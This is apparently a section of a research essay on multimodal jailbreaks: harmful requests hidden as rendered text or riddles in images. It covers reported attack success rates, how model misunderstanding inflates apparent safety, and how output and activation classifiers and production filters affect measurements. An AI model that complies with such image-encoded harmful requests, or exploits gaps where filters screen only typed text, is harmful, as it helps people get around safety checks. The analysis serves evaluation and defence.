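Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harm that an image conveys. The results for encoded requests on Claude Haiku 4.5 and context requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro support this, but the results do not show that safety training is always less effective on images than on text. Outsiders also do not know what safety data the commercial models had, so a developer may have trained one model on encoded images and another only on encoded text.

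Attacks that render requests as plain text in an image still work on some models. FigStep succeeded on 45.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the best of five attempts, but on 3.8% with GPT-5.2. The test had no text-only version for comparison.

### When misunderstanding passes for safety

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it doesn't understand the request. Azulay and colleagues found that models misunderstood riddles more often as images than as text. They attribute the image riddles' lower success rate to this ambiguity rather than to better refusals.

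The attack success rate is the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{understands})$$

In a hypothetical example, a model understands 90% of text riddles and answers 40% of those harmfully, so its attack success rate on text is 36%. It understands only 30% of image riddles but answers 60% of those harmfully, so its rate on images is 18%. Images look twice as safe, even though the model is more likely to answer harmfully when it understands the riddle. If a later model understood 80% of image riddles and still answered 60% of those harmfully, the rate on images would rise to 48%.

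OpenAI's image score has the same weakness. An answer that misunderstands a harmful request does not break any policy, so it counts as safe. In this example, the score would be 64% for the text riddles and 82% for the image riddles.

Azulay and colleagues labelled misunderstandings separately, which is better, but they are hard to distinguish from full compliance. The three language models that judged each answer included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were also being tested. All three judges agreed on 84.3% of answers. Of the disagreements, 35.4% were between misunderstanding and full compliance, and only 3.8% were between refusal and full compliance. The judges could tell a refusal from harmful help, but not always whether the help was for the right task. Azulay and colleagues broke ties in favour of the less harmful label, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

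Alexander Wei and colleagues predict that new abilities open new gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo had seemed safe against encoded text because it could not read such text. Azulay and colleagues similarly warn that their image attacks may become more effective as models get better at visual reasoning. That ability is improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 71.7% on OpenAI's internal test of image understanding, compared with 47.4% for GPT-6, according to Mondo's news report *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model*.

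Better understanding does not necessarily lead to more harmful answers, since a model that solves a riddle may also recognise why it should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, presumably the more capable of the two Gemini models, answered far fewer encoded requests than Gemini 3 Flash in both media. This is consistent with the prediction if Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety training covered such requests. Researchers could test the prediction by giving the same image riddles to successive models from one developer and counting refusals and misunderstandings separately. If misunderstandings fell without a matching rise in refusals, the improved understanding would have opened a safety gap.

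A small experiment by Azulay and colleagues suggests that a model can work out an implied meaning without refusing. In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the hidden harmful object scored high in the layers that process meaning, but activation along the refusal direction was weaker than for an openly harmful picture. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and a model could identify a hidden object without recognising the harm.

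### Classifiers that check the answer

A developer can also check the model's answers with an output classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful content. The answer is text whether the request came as text or as an image, so the classifier does not need to decode the picture. This meets part of the demand for safety-capability parity, because the classifier can be much less capable than the model it checks.

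Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters. It flagged most of the harmful answers to encoded image requests and rarely flagged refusals. But refusals are easy to tell apart from harmful instructions, and a product also needs a classifier that does not flag ordinary helpful answers, including those on sensitive subjects.

An output classifier works only if the answer itself looks harmful. It would probably miss much of the harm that comes from combining text and image, such as advice on shutter speeds for the photographer on the railway track, or coordinates that mark a target in a picture. To catch these cases, the classifier would also have to see the image, and would then have the same trouble as the model in interpreting it.

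OpenAI also uses activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These monitor the model as it generates an answer and can stop an unsafe one before it is finished. Whether a request arrives as text or as an image may affect them more than it affects a classifier that reads the finished text, because images shift a model's activations. A classifier trained mostly on activations from typed requests could miss the same harm in a picture.

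### Credit for a product's refusals

In the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI reports that the model, together with a refusal system, reached its target of refusing 100% of harmful requests in screenshots. OpenAI also extracted the text from images and scored it with its moderation tools. Such a filter can catch a harmful sentence in an image even if the model's safety training never carried over to rendered text, so the 100% figure does not show that the training carried over.

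Current products have more layers of protection. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and detection after the fact as separate safeguards. Trained refusals can still improve a great deal. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity than Mythos 5.1, which is offered to vetted users. A tester could therefore find different refusal rates for the two products although their training is identical. Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests, so safeguards as well as training can cause over-refusal.

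OpenAI runs its text benchmark and jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. Outside researchers who use a hosted model test it together with any filters the provider applies. The two kinds of result are therefore not directly comparable, and a low attack success rate measured by outside researchers, such as GPT-5.2's, may be partly due to a filter.

Filters could also contribute to the difference: if a provider screened typed requests but not images, harmful requests in images would get through more often even if the model treated both alike. This could in principle explain Claude Haiku 4.5's gap on encoded requests, and the published rates cannot rule it out. Running the same pairs of requests with each safeguard on and then off would show whether filters cause the gap, but only the developer can do that.
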